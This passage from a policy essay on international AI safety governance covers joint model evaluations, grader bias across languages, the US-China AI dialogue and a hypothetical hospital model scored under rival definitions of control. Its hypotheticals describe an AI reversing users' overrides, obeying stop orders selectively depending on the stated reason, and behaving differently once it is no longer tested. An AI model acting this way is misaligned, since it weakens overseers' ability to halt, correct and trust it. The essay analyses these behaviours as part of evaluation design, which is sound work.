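The loss-of-control entries fit Dong's theory less well. If definitions mainly served national interests, the American experts and the EU's drafters would have had little reason to name the same causes, and TC260 would have had little reason to warn of an AI that competes with humanity for control, a danger Dong treats as an American theme. Li's admission that Chinese writers had no definition does not obviously serve a national interest either. Dong's description of the United States was also out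 of date when she published it in September 2025, because the Trump administration was by then avoiding the word "safety", as Siddiqui and colleagues note.

The contrast with nuclear weapons is doubtful too. Blast and radiation can be measured, but those measurements don't determine what counts as a threat or a deterrent, and the nuclear powers needed ten years to agree on a glossary.

Dong's argument also applies to her own article, which appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper. She concludes that a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and that different models of governance should compete and learn from each other. This conclusion suits a government that doesn't want to adopt Western rules. It may still be right, because a definition can serve its author's interests and also describe a real danger. Dong accepts this when she writes that solid technical research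 and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks.

Her colleague Lu Chuanying was more hopeful at the Brookings panel. He said governments had spent years negotiating norms for responsible state behavior in cyberspace, then accused each other of breaking them because violations were hard to verify. He thought AI safety offered more common ground because it is more technical. His argument applies to questions such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, which American and Chinese engineers can test in the same way, but not to whether a model's answer about Xinjiang is safe.

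## What a joint evaluation can measure

Two rival governments could use a joint evaluation to study whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Bodies from both countries would test the same AI system by an agreed method. An international network of public institutes has run joint evaluations since 2024, but China and Russia are not members. The United States helped lead the first test but is missing from the published lists of participants in the next two.

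### The institutes that test together

The network links bodies that study advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It dates from November 2024, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

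After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops the word "safety", which the Trump administration was avoiding by then. It also suits members who may disagree, since they can measure how often a model refuses a request without agreeing on whether it should.

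| Exercise | Participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the United States, the UK and Singapore | Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages |
| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Two models with downloadable weights, on harmful requests in ten languages |
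| July 2025 | The same nine | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

Of the four powers compared here, only the EU took part in both later exercises. Its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The network has since concentrated on guidance. Its members met in Seoul to continue work on shared methods, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, dealt with defining the objective of an evaluation before it turned to running one. This order is sensible because evaluators can't tell which of a model's answers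 are failures until they have decided what they want from it.

### Translation, graders and settings

The institutes have learned more from the exercises about testing than about the models. In the first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the same model on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company of that name). Members documented their methods, fixed errors in the code together and compared results. The account NIST published focuses on method "rather than the output of the testing itself".

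Small differences in method can change a score. If one laboratory stops an agent after 30 actions and another allows 100, only the second can see it complete a break-in that takes 45. The first would report that the agent can't do it, and both reports would accurately describe what happened.

The second exercise, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), dealt with translation. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), it examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual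 property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers also concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture. For example, a request for help stealing an American's Social Security number makes little sense when translated word for word into Japanese. A model might then give a harmless answer because the prompt is confusing, and a tester could mistake this for a safeguard.

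Another difficulty was that the testers used both people and a language model to grade the answers, and the automated grader was not equally dependable in every language. Suppose a model refuses a share r of harmful requests. The grader recognises a share s of these refusals, but also mistakes a share f of the other answers for refusals. The refusal rate it reports is

reported rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

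Suppose the model really refuses 90% of harmful requests in both English and Kiswahili:

| | Refusals recognised (s) | Other answers mistaken for refusals (f) | Reported refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 2% | 88.4% |
| Kiswahili | 85% | 10% | 77.5% |

The model seems to be about 11 points less safe in Kiswahili, but the whole gap comes from the grader. If people check a sample of the answers, they can estimate s and f and work backwards:

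r = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For Kiswahili this gives (0.775 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 90%. The correction works only if the people agree on what they are looking for. They can write a rule for an answer that begins "I can't help with that" and then helps anyway. But a Chinese grader and an American one may disagree on whether an answer about Taiwan is acceptable, even after reading the same rule, and then there is no single r to recover.

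Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because they can do harm partway through a task. An agent might correctly refuse to pay a forged invoice after it has already emailed a client's bank details to the forger, and someone who checked only the final result would miss the leak. The third exercise covered leaks and fraud as well as hacking, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). UK AISI says the exercise aimed to advance the science of agent evaluation and build common practices, so the results shouldn't be read as a ranking of models.

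### "Super Intelligence" in Washington, "AI" in Beijing

The United States and China discuss AI through a separate, much newer channel. They discussed an official dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of their trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

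Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own text on the result. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one came from the State Council. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
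| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's text doesn't use it. The American and Chinese texts probably cover the same systems, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The difference could matter later, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. An official who read the American text in that sense could decide that no incident so far was serious enough to report.

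The governments also want different things from the talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that hours later Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". A foreign reporter then asked China's foreign ministry whether the new mechanism reflected the narrower American approach, with its focus on safety and alerts. The spokesman replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state media outlet China Economic Net, listed 系统安全可控, "safe and controllable systems", among the subjects for the dialogue but did not define the phrase.

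On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange of practices would not be a joint evaluation, since each country could go on testing only its own models.

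It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate session. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no session of the dialogue and no new agreement on AI. The next day, however, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

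Describing this agreement, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A warship's automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles might break the first version but is unlikely to break the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

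The incident channel was also unfinished in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrased Bessent as saying the two countries "are establishing" it. Public statements did not reveal who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires only the recognition of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. He suggested named contacts, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents.

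Incidents will be difficult to classify. The coding system's deletion of a company's database counts as a loss of control under the EU Code's definition but not under the International AI Safety Report's. If the two governments report everything that fits the broader definition, they may miss important warnings among minor ones. If they use the narrower definition, the first alert might come too late to help.

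Even if the threshold is clear, the other side may not answer. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, another researcher Lim and Kok interviewed, doubted that the two countries would use the channel effectively and noted that companies have no part in it. Leaving companies out is a serious gap because a developer will often know about an incident before its government does.

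### One model, four tests

Suppose evaluators from China, Russia, the United States and the EU agree to test Tero, an imaginary model from a company in Uruguay. Tero books appointments for a hospital and answers callers' questions. The evaluators run four tests:

- **Operator's stop command.** The hospital's duty manager orders Tero to stop 1,000 times, in the middle of various tasks. It stops within ten seconds 998 times.
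- **User's override.** A clerk changes 1,000 of Tero's bookings. In 940 cases the change lasts, and in 60 Tero later restores its own booking.
- **Supplier's remote cut-off.** The company tries to shut Tero down from Montevideo 20 times without the hospital's permission, and succeeds every time.
- **Politically barred questions.** The evaluators ask 300 questions that Chinese rules require a model to refuse. Tero refuses 60.

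They then apply five definitions to the same results:

| Definition | Stop: 99.8% | Override: 94% | Remote cut-off: 100% | Refusals: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO controllability | In favour | In favour | In favour, if the supplier is authorised | Irrelevant |
| Chinese "secure and controllable" | Not scored | Not scored | Against | Not scored |
| EU human oversight | In favour | Mostly in favour | Not covered | Irrelevant |
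| US governability | In favour | Restored bookings may be unintended behaviour | Left open | Irrelevant |
| Russian "national" model (draft rules) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Tero's maker isn't Russian, so the model can't get national status in Russia, whatever its scores. The evaluators would probably reach the same verdict under Russia's preliminary standard on controllability as under the ISO standard.

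The evaluators can all accept the four scores. They disagree only about what the scores imply, and how much they disagree varies from test to test.

All of them could accept the result of the stop test. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, two failures in 1,000 give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.63%, or one in 160. This figure is of no use in applying the Chinese procurement standard, but it is useful to TC260's engineers, because they recommend emergency switches in their safety frameworks. Knowing the failure rate doesn't settle who should be able to stop Tero.

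The result of the override test can depend on whether evaluators count the clerk's wishes or the hospital's. Suppose that in 45 of the 60 restored bookings, the clerk had moved a friend to the front of the queue, against the hospital's rules. The hospital would be glad that Tero changed these back. If it had no objection to the other 940 changes, Tero did what the hospital wanted in 985 cases out of 1,000 and what the clerk wanted in 940. An EU evaluator would also ask whether the clerk was the person responsible for oversight, since Article 14 of the AI Act requires that person to be able to reverse the output. The evaluators can accept both figures if they report whose wishes each one measures.

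The Chinese standard forbids only unauthorised control by the supplier, so the verdict on the remote cut-off test can depend on the hospital's contract. If the contract lets the supplier shut Tero down when it leaks patient records, and the supplier uses the power only for that, its success in all 20 trials no longer counts against it. The joint team can therefore report that the supplier can cut the service off, but each country has to judge whether the hospital should accept this.

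The refusal test is the least useful. None of the five definitions of control relies on it, although a Chinese official could cite CISS's clause on legal compliance to argue that it should count. China's content standard tests safety and has a pass mark of 95%, which Tero would miss. An American buyer who wants truthful answers might think 60 refusals are too many. Any change that brought Tero closer to passing in Beijing would make it less acceptable to that buyer, and further testing can't settle whether Beijing or the buyer should be its principal.

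Evaluators can find good candidates for joint publication by imagining that they have swapped requirements and checking which results would stay the same. If a Chinese and an American evaluator swapped, both would still want Tero to stop when an authorised manager tells it to, but their verdicts on the refusals would be reversed.

It would be a mistake to combine the four scores into one. Suppose the team also tests a second imaginary model, Rhea. Some evaluators count the remote cut-off and the refusals as strengths. Others count them as weaknesses and subtract each of these two scores from 100 before they take the average:

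| | Stop | Override | Cut-off | Refusals | Average if the last two are strengths | Average if they are weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tero | 99.8 | 94 | 100 | 20 | 78.5 | 68.5 |
| Rhea | 97 | 90 | 0 | 95 | 70.5 | 73.0 |

The first group ranks Tero higher and the second ranks Rhea higher, but both agree that Tero is easier to stop and override. A single "controllability score" would hide that agreement.

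### Four remedies and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to publish the controller, the principal and the requirement with every score. For Tero's first test, the entry might read: "Controller: the duty manager. Principal: the hospital. Requirement: output ends within ten seconds of an order." A reader in another country could then see whether the result is relevant to her own question. A blank controller entry from a government would also be informative.

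Armies and intelligence agencies will object that they can't reveal who can halt their systems. They could publish a category, such as "military operator", but an outsider couldn't check it. Even an accurate label can mislead, since a ministry could name a hospital as the system's principal while telling the hospital what to do.

The evaluators could also test stopping and correction separately from values. They would use separate questions, graders and reports, so that an argument about Taiwan doesn't delay a report on the stop function. But a model's values can affect whether it stops, as with the receptionist in Chengdu that had a reason to evade the health bureau's order.

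The team can measure this by giving the same order for different reasons. Suppose the manager tells Tero 1,000 times to stop for maintenance, and it obeys 998 times. She then gives the order another 1,000 times, explaining that the health bureau doesn't want callers to hear about a new infection, and it obeys 910 times. The gap of 8.8 percentage points shows that Tero's response depends on the reason.

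Some people would admire Tero for this. A corrigibility researcher would be alarmed, because a model that decides which orders to obey may decide wrongly. Governments would probably agree with the researcher, whatever their politics, since each wants its own orders obeyed. The patients might disagree, because they would lose the information. The evaluators can publish both figures without taking sides.

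A third option is to limit joint work to dangers that all the governments recognise, such as models that copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues compared American and Chinese documents and found stronger agreement on some risks than on others, which supports this option. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal to the UN Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, he suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

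Governments are also most secretive about these subjects. A good test of whether a model can help attack a power grid contains much of what an attacker needs to know. Developers can train their models to pass if the questions are published, but nobody else can check the evaluators' work if they keep the questions secret.

A partial solution is for each side to run an agreed test on its own computers and publish only the result. Beforehand, the two sides could exchange a digital fingerprint of the test, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. This would prove that nobody had changed the questions afterwards, but not that the tested model was the one customers use or that the government reported the result honestly. To check either of those, the other side would need some access to the model.

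Access is difficult to arrange between rivals. Lim and Kok report that US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of copying American models by training on their output, and that Beijing called the accusation "groundless". According to AsiaOne, Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was still unresolved after Shenzhen. Chinese officials also have reason for caution, because the US government has already used an evaluation of DeepSeek to argue against relying on foreign AI.

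Other countries worry that safety tests will become a reason to withhold technology. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new international AI organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A joint test that only the richest companies could afford to pass would partly justify this worry.

Some tests are more likely to help a rival than others. A detailed report on how a model breaks into servers could help another country build a better weapon. A method for checking that a model stops on command is less dangerous to share, because making a model easier to halt doesn't make it more capable. Still, an army that trusts its AI to stop on command may deploy it sooner, and a list of the conditions in which a particular model fails to stop would help anyone trying to sabotage that model. Governments could share the method but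 keep that list secret.

Limiting joint work in this way would leave out most everyday problems. Neither the bank in Lyon that approves 990 recommendations a week nor a supplier that triples a hospital's bill threatens humanity. The EU and China would still have to handle such cases under their own rules.

Keeping parallel glossaries, as the American and Chinese experts did, would let a joint team start work without first negotiating common definitions. Each party would state what it means by "controllability" or "loss of control", and the team would record which definition each test uses. Four parties would have six pairs of definitions to compare for each term, where two parties have only one. Translators would have to check each pair in both languages, and a company that sells in all four markets would still face four sets of requirements. Separate definitions can also become negotiating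 positions that officials feel they must defend. But common definitions could take years to negotiate, and a model may be out of use before they are ready.

In December 2026 UK AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. This makes any score from a joint evaluation less reliable, including the 99.8% that everyone could agree on, because a future version of Tero might obey during a test and behave differently afterwards without its monitors noticing. The evaluators should publish the model version and test date with each result, repeat the stop test after every major update, and include trials in which the model has no obvious sign that anyone is testing it.
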